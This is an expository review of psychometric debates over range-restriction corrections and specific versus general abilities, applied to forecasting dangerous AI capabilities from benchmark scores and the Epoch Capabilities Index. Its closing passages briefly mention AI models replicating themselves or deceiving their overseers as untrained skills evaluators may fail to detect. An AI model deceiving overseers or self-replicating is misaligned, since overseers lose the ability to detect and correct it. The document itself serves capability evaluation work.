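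Sackett and colleagues have since revised their view of how severe the restriction was in the older studies. Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis gave a u of .77, not .67. Both figures compare workers in one job with workers in all jobs, but an employer needs a comparison with the applicants for that job. Sackett and Ostgaard (1994), in *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms for Cognitive Ability Tests*, measured this difference in 80 jobs with the Wonderlic, a test of general ability. Leaving aside the simplest work, the standard deviation among applicants for one job was on average 10% smaller than among a large group of applicants for many jobs. In their reply to critics, Sackett and colleagues reduce the comparison group's standard deviation by this 10%, which raises u from .77 to .86.

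The next table shows the corrected value of .31 for each estimate of u. The third column uses the direct formula. The fourth uses Hunter, Schmidt and Le's method for indirect selection and assumes that the test has a reliability of .80 among applicants. This method removes the effect of test errors from the workers' correlation, applies the formula to the spread of ability itself, and then restores the effect of test errors, because employers can only use the imperfect test.

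| Source of the estimate | u | Direct formula | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | .31 | .31 |
| Later studies of the battery, adjusted by 10% | .94 | .33 | .34 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, adjusted by 10% | .86 | .35 | .38 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, unadjusted | .77 | .39 | .45 |
| Hunter | .67 | .44 | .57 |

By the estimates Sackett's side now gives for job applicants, leaving out the correction lowers validity by .02 to .07. That fits their claim that they underestimate validity only modestly, though .07 is not trivial. Correcting with Hunter's u would still give a much higher validity, especially with the indirect method.

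### The case for a larger correction

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) first dispute the claim that the basis of hiring seldom correlates above .50 with ability. The basis of hiring here is the employer's overall judgement of who is suitable, not a single interview or test. They argue that a correlation as high as .90 is not implausible and that companies often hire 30% of applicants or fewer. At those values u would be .63, lower than Hunter's figure. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues underestimated the effect of range restriction by relying on Hunter, Schmidt and Le's Case IV method.

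Kulikowski explains how employers might select strongly on ability without giving a test. They ask for educational qualifications, which partly reflect ability, and hold interviews, in which able people tend to do better. They also look for people who can plan, solve problems and learn, which is much of what psychologists mean by general mental ability. In addition, workers tend to move towards jobs that match their level of ability.

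Such influences can add up. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to three selection methods, each of which correlates .45 with ability and .25 with each of the others. The total correlates .64 with ability. If the employer hires half the applicants on this total, u is about .86. This is more restriction than any one method would cause, but much less than Hunter's figure of .67 implies. To reach that figure, employers would have to judge ability almost as accurately as a test does.

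In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) accept that some settings produce severe restriction but consider them uncommon. They add that the original studies often do not record how the companies hired their workers. Without those records, nobody can calculate the correlation in dispute, which weakens both sides' case.

The critics also dispute that predictive and concurrent studies differ in range restriction. If range restriction were much greater in predictive studies, their uncorrected correlations should be lower. Cucina and Hayes cite a meta-analysis by Pearlman, Schmidt and Hunter (1980) in which the averages were almost the same, .23 for predictive studies and .21 for concurrent ones. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, cite a similar conclusion by Schmitt and colleagues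 (1984). They also note that few predictive studies involve purely direct selection, since companies usually consider other information too.

Sackett and colleagues reply that what matters is whether the company used the test to hire, and that the 1980 analysis did not separate studies on this point. Schmitt and colleagues did. Their average validities for cognitive tests were:

- .34 in concurrent studies;
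- .30 in predictive studies in which the company did not use the test to hire;
- .26 in predictive studies in which it did.

This ordering supports Sackett's side. If the concurrent studies had no range restriction, and range restriction alone explained why the correlation was .26 rather than .34 in studies that used the test for selection, u in those studies would be about .74. But the correlation was also .04 lower in the predictive studies that did not use the test than in the concurrent ones, and selection on the test cannot explain that. The groups evidently differed in other ways too, so .74 is only a rough estimate.

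Sackett and colleagues also concede that most selection in predictive studies is indirect, because a test is usually one of several. But the test still correlates strongly with the hiring decision because it counts towards it. If three equally weighted tests correlate .25 with one another, each correlates .71 with the total, and hiring half the applicants would leave a u of about .82. A test that played no part in the decision would lose as much of its spread only if it were unusually closely related to the methods that did.

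Researchers also disagree about what to do when they lack the applicants' standard deviation. Oh, Mendoza and Le point out that concurrent studies contain no applicants, so requiring applicant data would exclude nearly all of them from correction. Making no correction assumes that u is exactly 1, which is also a guess. They note that u averages about .90 for personality tests and .70 for cognitive ability tests. They would estimate the missing standard deviation from national norms for job applicants, reduced because scores vary less within one occupation.

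Sackett and colleagues respond that they favour correction whenever researchers know u for the test, or know both how selective the hiring was and how closely the basis for hiring correlated with the test. They say they doubt Hunter's figure of .67 more than his general approach. Their own calculation of .86 is close to what Oh, Mendoza and Le recommend, since it takes the standard deviation of a broad group and reduces it by 10%. But Hunter's group consisted of workers, whereas Sackett and Ostgaard derived the 10% from applicants, and nobody has shown that the same reduction suits both.

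The size of the reduction matters too. Sackett and Ostgaard found that 90% of occupations had an applicant spread within 20% of the broad group's, so they suggested that cautious researchers reduce the broad group's spread by 20%. This changes Salgado and Moscoso's u from .77 to .96, and the correction then raises the correlation only from .31 to .32.

The dispute has continued. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) brought together six authors who had criticised the revision in separate articles two years earlier. It affirms the evidence for using these tests in both hiring and admissions.

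### Applicants or the whole workforce?

The two sides disagree partly because they have different populations in mind. Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce. The unemployed people who took the General Aptitude Test Battery had not yet applied for a particular job, and Cucina and Hayes think they probably resembled the whole US workforce. An employment counsellor wants to know how well ability predicts performance among people who might enter any job. A company choosing among its own applicants needs the correlation in that narrower group, where Cucina and Hayes concede that validity for supervisors' ratings may be lower.

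The critics disagree about why workers in one job vary so little. Kulikowski stresses that people sort themselves into jobs that suit their ability. Cucina and Hayes doubt this for the studies Hunter used, because people judge their own ability poorly and only 4% of the studies covered jobs that required a college or advanced degree. They conclude that no one has a solid explanation for the .67. If sorting explains it, a company should not correct for the range restriction that happened before people applied, because its applicants are already a narrow group.

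*Naturally occurring selection*, a study that simulated the US labour market, supports this last point. It attributes the narrow range of ability among applicants for one occupation mainly to educational requirements. It also reports that corrections based on the whole population have sometimes implied, implausibly, that a test predicts performance perfectly.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, compared Wonderlic scores from four periods and found that scores varied less and less among applicants within an occupation. They attribute this to rising levels of education. Many employers now ask for a degree, so much of the selection on ability takes place before anyone applies. Steel and Fariborzi then analysed 649 validity coefficients from the Wonderlic and the General Aptitude Test Battery. When they used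 the spread of scores among an occupation's applicants instead of national norms, range restriction corrections were minimal in about 75% of recent cases.

This supports Sackett's view that large corrections are usually wrong for today's employers. It also partly supports the critics, because ability may matter a good deal for performance even if it predicts little among applicants whom schools and colleges have already sorted. Steel and Fariborzi therefore consider degree requirements a very inefficient way to test ability.

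Their most striking comparison is between historical corrected estimates and contemporary ones. At the extreme, the share of variance explained fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, or from a correlation of about .65 to one of about .16. They think the filtering effect of education is responsible, but other changes, such as different jobs or different ways of rating performance, probably contributed. Under the direct formula, narrowing alone could reduce .65 to .16 only if the spread of ability fell to about a fifth of its former size, and no occupation's applicants are likely to be that uniform.

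### What a correction needs

Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, rejects any use of corrected validities in selection as a dubious practice. One of his reasons, as Sackett and colleagues describe it, is that range restriction exists in the real world, so a corrected figure describes an unreal situation. They answer that an employer chooses among real applicants, who usually vary more than the people already hired, so the corrected figure is an estimate for a real group.

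Whether a corrected correlation is a good estimate for a group depends on the evidence about how widely scores vary in that group. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points among workers in one occupation, 6.0 among applicants for it and 7.5 in the national workforce, and the correlation with performance among the workers is .25. The direct formula gives .28 for the applicants and .34 for the workforce. Both can be right for their own groups, but a company that used .34 to decide whether to buy the test would overestimate its value. A researcher who reports a corrected figure should therefore name the target population and give its standard deviation on the same test, or a reasoned range of values if nobody has measured it. The researcher should also describe how people came to be in the studied group, because that determines whether the direct formula applies.

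The target group can also be narrower than the group studied. U is then below 1, and the formula lowers the correlation. If the correlation is .90 in the group studied and the target group has half the spread, U is .5 and the correlation in the target group is about .72. An evaluator would need this adjustment to estimate a correlation among AI models released at about the same time from one measured across models released over several years.

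## Do specific abilities add to the prediction once general ability is known?

An employer who tests applicants' general mental ability can also test narrower abilities matched to the job, such as spatial reasoning for pilots or arithmetic for bookkeepers. For several decades, most personnel psychologists believed that adding these narrower tests hardly improves predictions of how well applicants will do. Their best-known evidence came from the US military, which gives all recruits the same set of tests and then trains them for many different jobs.

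### The Air Force studies

*Differential Validity of a Differential Aptitude Test* (Ree and Earles, 1990) analysed the records of about 78,000 Air Force recruits, each trained for one of 89 jobs. All had taken the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, whose ten subtests range from word knowledge and arithmetic to mechanics, electronics and speed at simple clerical tasks. The outcome to be predicted was each recruit's final grade in technical school.

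Ree and Earles needed measures of general and specific ability that did not overlap, so they converted the ten subtests into ten *principal components*, each a weighted total of the subtests. The first component captures as much of the variance in all ten subtests as possible. Each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier components. They used the first component to measure general mental ability (*g*) and the other nine to measure specific abilities. In a sample of 9,173 young people, weighted to represent the country, the first component accounted for 64% of the variance. The second, which contrasts speed with technical knowledge, accounted for 13%.

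The general component was the best predictor of grades in all 89 jobs. Specific components improved the prediction in about three-quarters of the jobs, but on average they raised R², the share of variance explained, by only .022. If general ability alone had a validity of .60, adding the specific components would raise it to about .62. Ree and Earles noted that even this gain could be useful to an employer that processes as many people as the armed forces do.

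Ree and his co-authors made the finding famous with two papers whose titles end in "not much more than g". The first, in 1991, was about training. In the second, in 1994, they used work samples to measure job performance and again found that specific abilities added only a little to the prediction.

Thorndike (1986), in *The Role of General Ability in Prediction*, had already shown why a specialised set of tests can predict less well in practice than expected. If an employer chooses the test weights that best predict performance among its current workers, those weights also fit chance patterns in that group. Thorndike therefore calculated weights in one group and tested them on a second. The table compares the resulting R² with that of a general factor score, which uses the same weights for every job or school subject.

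| Criterion | Tailored weights, original group | Tailored weights, new group | General factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades in six high-school subjects | .36 | .34 | .28 |
| Grades in 35 Army technical schools | .56 | .49 | .45 |
| Performance in 28 civilian occupations | .21 | .10 | .12 |

The Army classes averaged about 280 students, and the tailored weights kept a small advantage over the general score in new classes. Most of the civilian samples had only 50 to 100 workers. In the civilian data, the tailored weights lost half their R² when applied to a new group and predicted less well than the general score. Thorndike estimated that the two methods predict equally well when the weights are based on roughly 100 to 200 people.

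### How overlap limits the increment

A second test can improve a forecast only with information that the first test lacks. Write r_gy for the correlation of general ability with the criterion, r_sy for that of the specific test with the criterion, and r_gs for the correlation between the two tests. Subtracting r_gy² from the earlier formula for two combined tests gives the increment directly:

increase in R² = (r_sy − r_gy r_gs)² / (1 − r_gs²)

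The product r_gy r_gs is the validity the specific test would have if it predicted the criterion only through its overlap with general ability. Suppose general ability has a validity of .50, for an R² of .250, and a specific test has a validity of .45. If the two tests correlate .80, the product is .40, so .45 is only slightly higher than expected from the overlap, and adding the specific test raises R² by about .007, to .257. If they correlate only .40, the product is .20, so most of the .45 does not come from the overlap, and the same test adds about .07, or about ten times as much.

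A specific test can also predict an outcome less well than its overlap with general ability implies. The regression then gives the test a negative weight. This happened in a study of law enforcement trainees, where a writing test correlated only .06 with shooting scores. Psychologists call such a test a *suppressor*, because subtracting part of its score from the general score removes something irrelevant to the outcome.

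### Did the early studies test the wrong abilities?

Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) argue in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* that specific abilities added little to the prediction in the early studies because those studies tested the abilities closest to general ability. The weights that Ree and Earles published support the premise that the tested abilities were close to general ability, since they imply that the ten military subtests correlated between .64 and .88 with the general component. The armed forces later dropped the two subtests least related to general ability, which made the battery an even purer measure of it.

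Nye and colleagues therefore carried out a meta-analysis with a wider range of abilities. They used only data collected since 1990, which gave them 896 correlations from 201 samples, 636 of them for narrow abilities. They sorted the tests using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely accepted classification that places 11 narrow abilities below general ability. The studies of job performance covered only six of the 11. Nye and colleagues corrected the correlations for errors in the criterion and for range restriction. The average u was .89, so the correction for range restriction was much milder than in older meta-analyses, where u was typically .65. They estimated how far the abilities overlap from 159 samples, most of them from the psychologist John Carroll's 1993 survey of ability research.

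Adding the six narrow abilities to general mental ability had these effects on R²:

| Criterion | General ability alone | With six narrow abilities | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the job's own tasks | .04 | .20 | .16 |
| Training performance | .12 | .45 | .33 |
| Helping colleagues and the organisation | .01 | .10 | .09 |

The increase for training is 15 times the Air Force figure. Applying the formula to each narrow ability separately shows that low overlap explains only part of this difference. The next table does this for task performance as rated by others, for which Nye and colleagues estimate the validity of general mental ability at .23.

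| Narrow ability | Correlation with general ability | Validity | Increase in R² if added alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving novel problems) | .72 | .14 | .001 |
| Reading and writing | .75 | .28 | .03 |
| Visual processing | .53 | .28 | .03 |
| Processing speed | .53 | .31 | .05 |
| General knowledge (of specialised subjects) | .52 | .33 | .06 |
| Quantitative knowledge | .85 | .33 | .07 |

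Quantitative knowledge adds the most to the prediction, even though it overlaps the most with general ability, because its validity is .10 higher than that of the general tests. Five of the six narrow abilities have higher validity than the general tests, whereas in the Air Force data the general component was the best predictor in every job. The narrow abilities may really predict better, but the difference may also arise because the estimates come from different studies. For example, only 15 studies examined processing speed, and their jobs and criteria may differ from those in the studies of general ability.

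The combined regression also gave general ability a weight of −.77 for task performance and −1.08 for training, as if, among people with the same narrow abilities, the more intelligent ones did much worse. Nye and colleagues attribute this to *multicollinearity*, heavy overlap among predictors that makes regression weights unstable. They repeated the analysis with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The weight for general ability then rose to about zero, and general knowledge and processing speed were the strongest predictors.

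Another of their analyses, which defined general ability as what the six narrow measures have in common rather than taking it from separate tests, gives a much smaller increment. This general factor alone predicted training performance with a coefficient of .57, which corresponds to an R² of about .32. The model that also included the narrow abilities had an R² of .37, so by this calculation they add about .05 rather than .33.

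Nye and colleagues emphasise instead that the coefficient for the general factor fell from .57 to .07 once the narrow abilities were in the model. This means that the six narrow measures together can replace the general factor, not that they add to it. The increment of .05 is still about twice the Air Force estimate, so their data support a larger role for specific abilities in training. The figure of .33 is probably due more to weak separate measures of general ability than to strong measures of narrow abilities.

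### Broad and narrow criteria

How much specific abilities add to the prediction also depends on how much the criterion covers. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks. Performance on each task correlates .40 with general ability and .40 with one specific ability that only this task needs. The ten specific abilities are uncorrelated with general ability and with each other, and everything else that affects performance is chance.

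For any single task, general ability and the matching specific ability predict performance equally well, and adding the specific ability doubles R² from .16 to .32. For the average of all ten tasks, the validity of general ability rises to .81 and that of each specific ability falls to .08, because general ability contributes to every task and each specific ability to only one. Adding one specific test to the general one then raises R² by less than .01.

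Supervisors' ratings of overall performance are broad in this way. Murphy argues in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* (2017) that research on specific abilities ended too early because it almost always relied on broad criteria. A small study by Serena Wee, who co-wrote the 2022 meta-analysis, fits this argument. It used the school grades of 219 students in Germany and their scores on three ability tests. According to *Commenting on the “Great Debate”* (2019), a review of the special journal issue in which the study appeared, general ability best predicted what the grades had in common, and verbal reasoning best predicted grades in English. However, the result for English disappeared under a second method, which controlled for general ability and general school performance.

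Matching a test to the job is not enough if the criterion stays broad. Nye and colleagues used job analyses, mostly from a US government database of occupations, to check whether each narrow ability was among the job's top requirements. Matched abilities had validities only .02 higher than unmatched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the criteria were too broad, because a quantitative test should predict performance on quantitative tasks, and few studies measured performance on such specific tasks. Murphy and two colleagues had offered another explanation in 2009: people who do well on the matched tests also tend to do well on the unmatched ones, so different combinations of the military subtests have very similar validities.

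Shooting a pistol at a stationary target is about as narrow as a measure of job performance can be. In *Is there a g in gunslinger?*, Cucina, Wilson and colleagues (2023) used the shooting scores of 22,525 US federal law enforcement trainees, including the 14,892 mentioned earlier. Two other groups had taken tests of logical reasoning, arithmetic and writing, and in these groups general ability predicted shooting scores with validities of .16 and .19. Adding any single test to general ability raised the uncorrected multiple correlation by at most .017.

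A subgroup of 254 officers also took ten tests of memory, visualisation and perceptual speed. Only one of all 13 tests, Hidden Patterns, made a statistically significant difference, raising the correlation from .13 to .19. It requires people to spot a simple figure inside a more complex one. The effect may be real, since aiming also involves picking out a shape. But even if none of the 13 tests added anything, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one result this strong, assuming the results were independent.

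Cucina and colleagues conclude that their results count against the rule that narrow tests best predict narrow criteria. The results do count against a simple version of the rule, in which any narrow test will do, but the trainees took no test of reaction time or of how steadily they could hold an arm and hand. Steadiness is unrelated to general ability, according to Carroll's survey, and it plainly matters for shooting. By the formula above, a steadiness test would therefore be much more likely to add substantially to the prediction than another test of reasoning or memory.

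Specialised tests have been more successful in flying. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent 1,000 applicants into pilot training without the usual screening. Thorndike compared two predictors of whether they passed. A battery weighted for pilots using years of research on large groups correlated .64 with passing. The simple sum of ten written tests, some of them meant for navigators, correlated .59. The sum, which serves as a measure of general ability, therefore explained 85% as much variance as the specialised battery.

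Among men who had first passed a qualifying examination, the correlations were .48 and .375, and the general measure explained only 61% as much variance. The examination correlated .78 with the general measure, so it had already removed most of those who would have failed for lack of general ability. Selecting people on general ability narrows the range of that ability among those who remain, and this range restriction weakens a general test more than a specific one. An employer whose applicants all hold the same demanding degree may therefore get more from specific tests than the Air Force did with ordinary recruits.

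A more recent study of 310 US Navy student pilots also found that adding another measure to a test of general ability improved prediction. The added measure was based on performing tasks and drew on visual processing, auditory processing and speed. It raised R² for several training outcomes by .08 to .10, about four times the average increase in the Air Force study. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also depended on physical coordination, so the result cannot show which ability improved the prediction.

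### Who gets credit for the shared variance?

Some researchers blame the small increments on the standard method, *hierarchical regression*. The analyst enters general ability first and then checks how much R² rises when specific abilities are added. Any variance that both could explain is credited to general ability because it was entered first. *Relative-importance methods* divide this shared variance among the predictors instead. Dominance analysis, for example, averages each predictor's contribution over every possible order of entry.

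In the worked example with an overlap of .80, the two tests together explain .257 of the variance. The order of entry makes a large difference to how much each test appears to contribute:

| Method | General ability | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| General ability enters first | .250 | .007 |
| Specific test enters first | .054 | .203 |
| Average of the two orders | .152 | .105 |

With the same data and forecasts, the specific test accounts for 3% of the explained variance by the usual method and 41% by the average. Nye and colleagues used a similar technique, relative weights analysis, and found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the explained variance for each of their three criteria, while general knowledge and processing speed each accounted for between 20% and 25%. Their analysis divided the explained variance among general ability and six other predictors, most of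 which partly measure general ability too, so its share was likely to be low even if it matters a great deal.

The right way to divide shared variance between general and specific abilities depends on what general ability is. Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor in 1904, thought that it causes people to do well or badly on many kinds of task. If so, the shared variance belongs to general ability, and it is correct to enter general ability into the regression first. Louis Thurstone regarded the general factor as a summary of several distinct abilities, in which case the variance of those abilities should not be credited to it. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”* distinguishes four such positions in recent research and recommends that researchers choose one before they analyse their data. Nye and colleagues concede that relative weights do not fit their own model, which treats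 whatever the narrow abilities share as general ability.

An employer does not need to settle this question. If it already uses a general test, adding the specific test in the example will raise R² by .007, whatever share of the explained variance a relative-importance method assigns to that test. The average is more useful to someone who wants to understand performance or has not yet chosen a test. The specific test alone explains .203 of the variance, almost as much as the general test, so an employer might prefer it if it is shorter or closer to the job.

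A related difficulty is that the first principal component captures as much variance as possible, so it includes some of what is unique to each subtest as well as what the subtests share. Nye and colleagues argue that Ree's method therefore credited general ability with variance that belonged to specific abilities. In the Air Force data, using principal components cannot have changed the general score much. Ree and Earles also estimated it with two kinds of factor analysis, which try to isolate the shared variance, and the three sets of scores correlated at least .996 with each other. The objection is stronger for their measures of specific ability, which were the remaining components. Most of these have no clear psychological meaning.

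Tests of specific abilities are also often less reliable than the general score. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* points out that researchers commonly measure each specific ability with three tests or fewer, whereas the general score draws on the whole battery. Specific abilities may therefore predict less well partly because they are measured with more error. This matters for theory, but an employer who uses a short test still has to work with its measurement error.

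### What the early findings established

Murphy thinks general ability will be hard to beat as a single, simple predictor of performance in almost any job, and the Air Force studies support him. But he calls it a uniquely bad choice for understanding why people succeed, because most general tests mix the ability to solve new problems with knowledge people already have. The early studies did not compare general ability with well-designed measures of intermediate abilities such as these. They showed only that the specific abilities in the military battery added little to the prediction of broad outcomes, not that specific abilities are unimportant.

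Some of these outcomes are "broad" only in a loose sense, since a final grade in one technical school covers a fairly specialised course. But the grade averages many lessons and tests, which favours general ability as a predictor, just as averaging over ten tasks does.

Ree restated his position with Thomas Carretta in 2022. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites their article among the evidence that specific abilities often add little or nothing, but also notes recent calls to re-examine the issue. Both sides accept that general ability predicts a wide range of outcomes, and the Air Force data show small gains from specific abilities in most jobs. The two sides disagree mainly about how large the gains become with other tests and narrower criteria, and too few studies have measured both in the same people.

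### What to expect from specific AI tests

These findings suggest that, for AI models, a specific test should add most to a general score when the dangerous capability is narrow and only weakly related to that score, and when the test measures what distinguishes the capability. Suppose that a general score and a specialised benchmark each correlate .70 with success at some dangerous task. The benchmark adds only .03 to R² if it correlates .90 with the general score, but .16 if it correlates .50.

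A benchmark with "cyber" or "biology" in its name may therefore add almost nothing to the prediction if the models that score well on it are the ones that score well on everything. Before relying on such a benchmark, an evaluator should multiply its correlation with the general score by the general score's correlation with the dangerous task, which gives .63 in the first case and .35 in the second, and compare the result to the benchmark's own correlation with the task. A specialised test should help more in predicting whether a model can break into one type of network than in predicting "cyber capability" as a whole, because the first target is narrower.

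In Thorndike's results, tailored weights began to match a general score in people at 100 to 200 cases. An evaluator who has results on a dangerous task for 30 or 40 models has far fewer cases, and closely related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated workers. With so few models, a regression on a dozen specialised benchmarks would mostly fit noise. It is safer to choose one specific test in advance, for a stated reason, and then check on new models whether it improves the forecast.

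## Do AI benchmark scores share a general factor?

How much a specialised benchmark can add to a general score depends on how strongly benchmark scores correlate and whether a single dimension explains the correlations. Researchers have studied both questions with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for tests of human ability.

### Factor analysis of a table of scores

The data form a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst converts every column to standard scores, so that benchmarks with different scales count equally, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. With a single general factor, each standard score has two parts:

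score of model m on benchmark b = λ_b f_m + e_mb

Here f_m is the model's position on the factor. The *loading* λ_b is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and e_mb is everything specific to that benchmark, including chance. If these specific parts are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate only because both depend on the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of .9, .8 and .7 would have correlations of .72, .63 and .56. The analyst starts with the observed correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them. If the first two benchmarks both test coding and correlate .90 instead of .72, one factor cannot explain all three correlations, and the analyst may add a second.

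Many studies use principal components instead, as Ree and Earles did with the Air Force tests. For p benchmarks with an average correlation of r̄, the first component's share of the total variance is at least

r̄ + (1 − r̄)/p

If ten benchmarks have an average correlation of .50, their first component must account for at least 55% of the variance. A dominant first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation and gives no information about what causes it.

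Analysts must also decide how many factors to keep. *Kaiser's rule* keeps every component that accounts for more variance than one average benchmark. *Parallel analysis* keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than the matching component in nearly all random-number tables of the same size as the score table.

### Why early studies found different numbers of factors

The first studies disagreed about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor. The tests correlated at .73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66%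 of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. It accounted for an estimated 94% of the variance in models' total scores, compared with the usual mid to high 80s in humans.

Ilić and Gignac gave two possible reasons why the factor was stronger in AI models than in people. Human test-takers get tired and lose concentration, which makes their results less consistent. The AI benchmarks were also more alike than the tests in a human battery, which probably made the factor look stronger. They preferred the term general "achievement" to "intelligence" because the benchmarks mostly tested acquired knowledge.

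Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but later studies have not settled the number of factors either. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

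Some of this disagreement comes from using different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained, whereas the study that found one factor used parallel analysis. Kaiser's rule is lenient when a table has few rows. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, more than a dozen components would pass it.

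The choice of models also matters. The team from Microsoft and several universities that developed ADeLe, the method of rating tasks by the abilities they demand, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models in the sample differ. An ability that every model has, or that none has, produces no variance and cannot appear as a factor. This is a serious limitation for forecasting danger, because as long as no model in a sample can replicate itself without help, autonomous replication will not show up as a factor, however different it is from the skills that benchmarks test.

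### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI assumes a single dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so developers rarely run the same ones on an old model and a new one.

The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

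expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A model needs 2.77/α more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of .08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of .21.

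| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level better than WeirdML does, but it is less useful for models far above or below that level, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark put the two benchmarks on a common scale. If each benchmark has a slope of .10, and one model scores 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one, the formula places its capability 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 20 points harder. If an early model was tested only on the old benchmark and a recent model only on the new one, and both scored 50%, the recent model's capability is 20 points higher.

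Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that minimised the squared differences between expected and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index draws on 41 benchmarks and estimates them with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

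The scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so adding 50 points to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its estimates for other models can change as new data come in, even if nobody has retested those models.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A developer could build such a model for attacking computer systems, and its general score would understate the danger. Epoch AI also calculates domain-specific versions of the ECI for fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains another implication of the comparison with IQ, which is that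 the size of an interval depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same practical improvement as a rise from 150 to 160.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, but they wanted to see how well the simplest assumption, that one number is enough, would work. On average, the index explained 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. They fitted the curves to these same scores, so the percentages partly reflect a good fit to known data.

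Ho and colleagues' test on METR's time horizons is more demanding. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They used about 60% of the models METR had tested to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. Their index explained 85% of the variance, a correlation of .92. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. One mathematics benchmark explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

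This result is closer to a validity coefficient than a correlation between two of the index's own benchmarks would be. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the index includes coding benchmarks, so the predictor and the criterion depend on many of the same skills.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the same data in late 2025. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, and extracted principal components. The first component explained about half the variance, and every major benchmark in the analysis had a positive weight on it.

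Half is much less than the 75% found with 10 benchmarks from one leaderboard. Epoch AI's collection is more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use, and many of its scores come from outside groups that ran the tests in different ways. The variety and the differences in testing would both reduce the correlations. Filling in missing scores from similar models probably increases them, since it removes some of the peculiarities of individual models.

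The second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very difficult mathematics. Five of Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores on it and five OpenAI models had the lowest, which is why Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software repair benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a visual geography test. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

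Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

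Factor analysis cannot show whether the factor f in the formula is an ability inside the model or the developer's overall effort (money, computing power and training data), which would raise each separate skill by a similar amount. If every benchmark has a loading of .9, for example, any two of them correlate .81 under either explanation.

Whether one ability governs all skills or developers improve each skill separately matters most for skills that nobody trains for. Most developers do not deliberately train their models to replicate themselves or deceive their overseers. If one ability governs all skills, these untrained skills could also correlate .9 with the general score, and an evaluator could forecast them from ordinary benchmarks. If developers improve each skill separately, the correlation could be zero.

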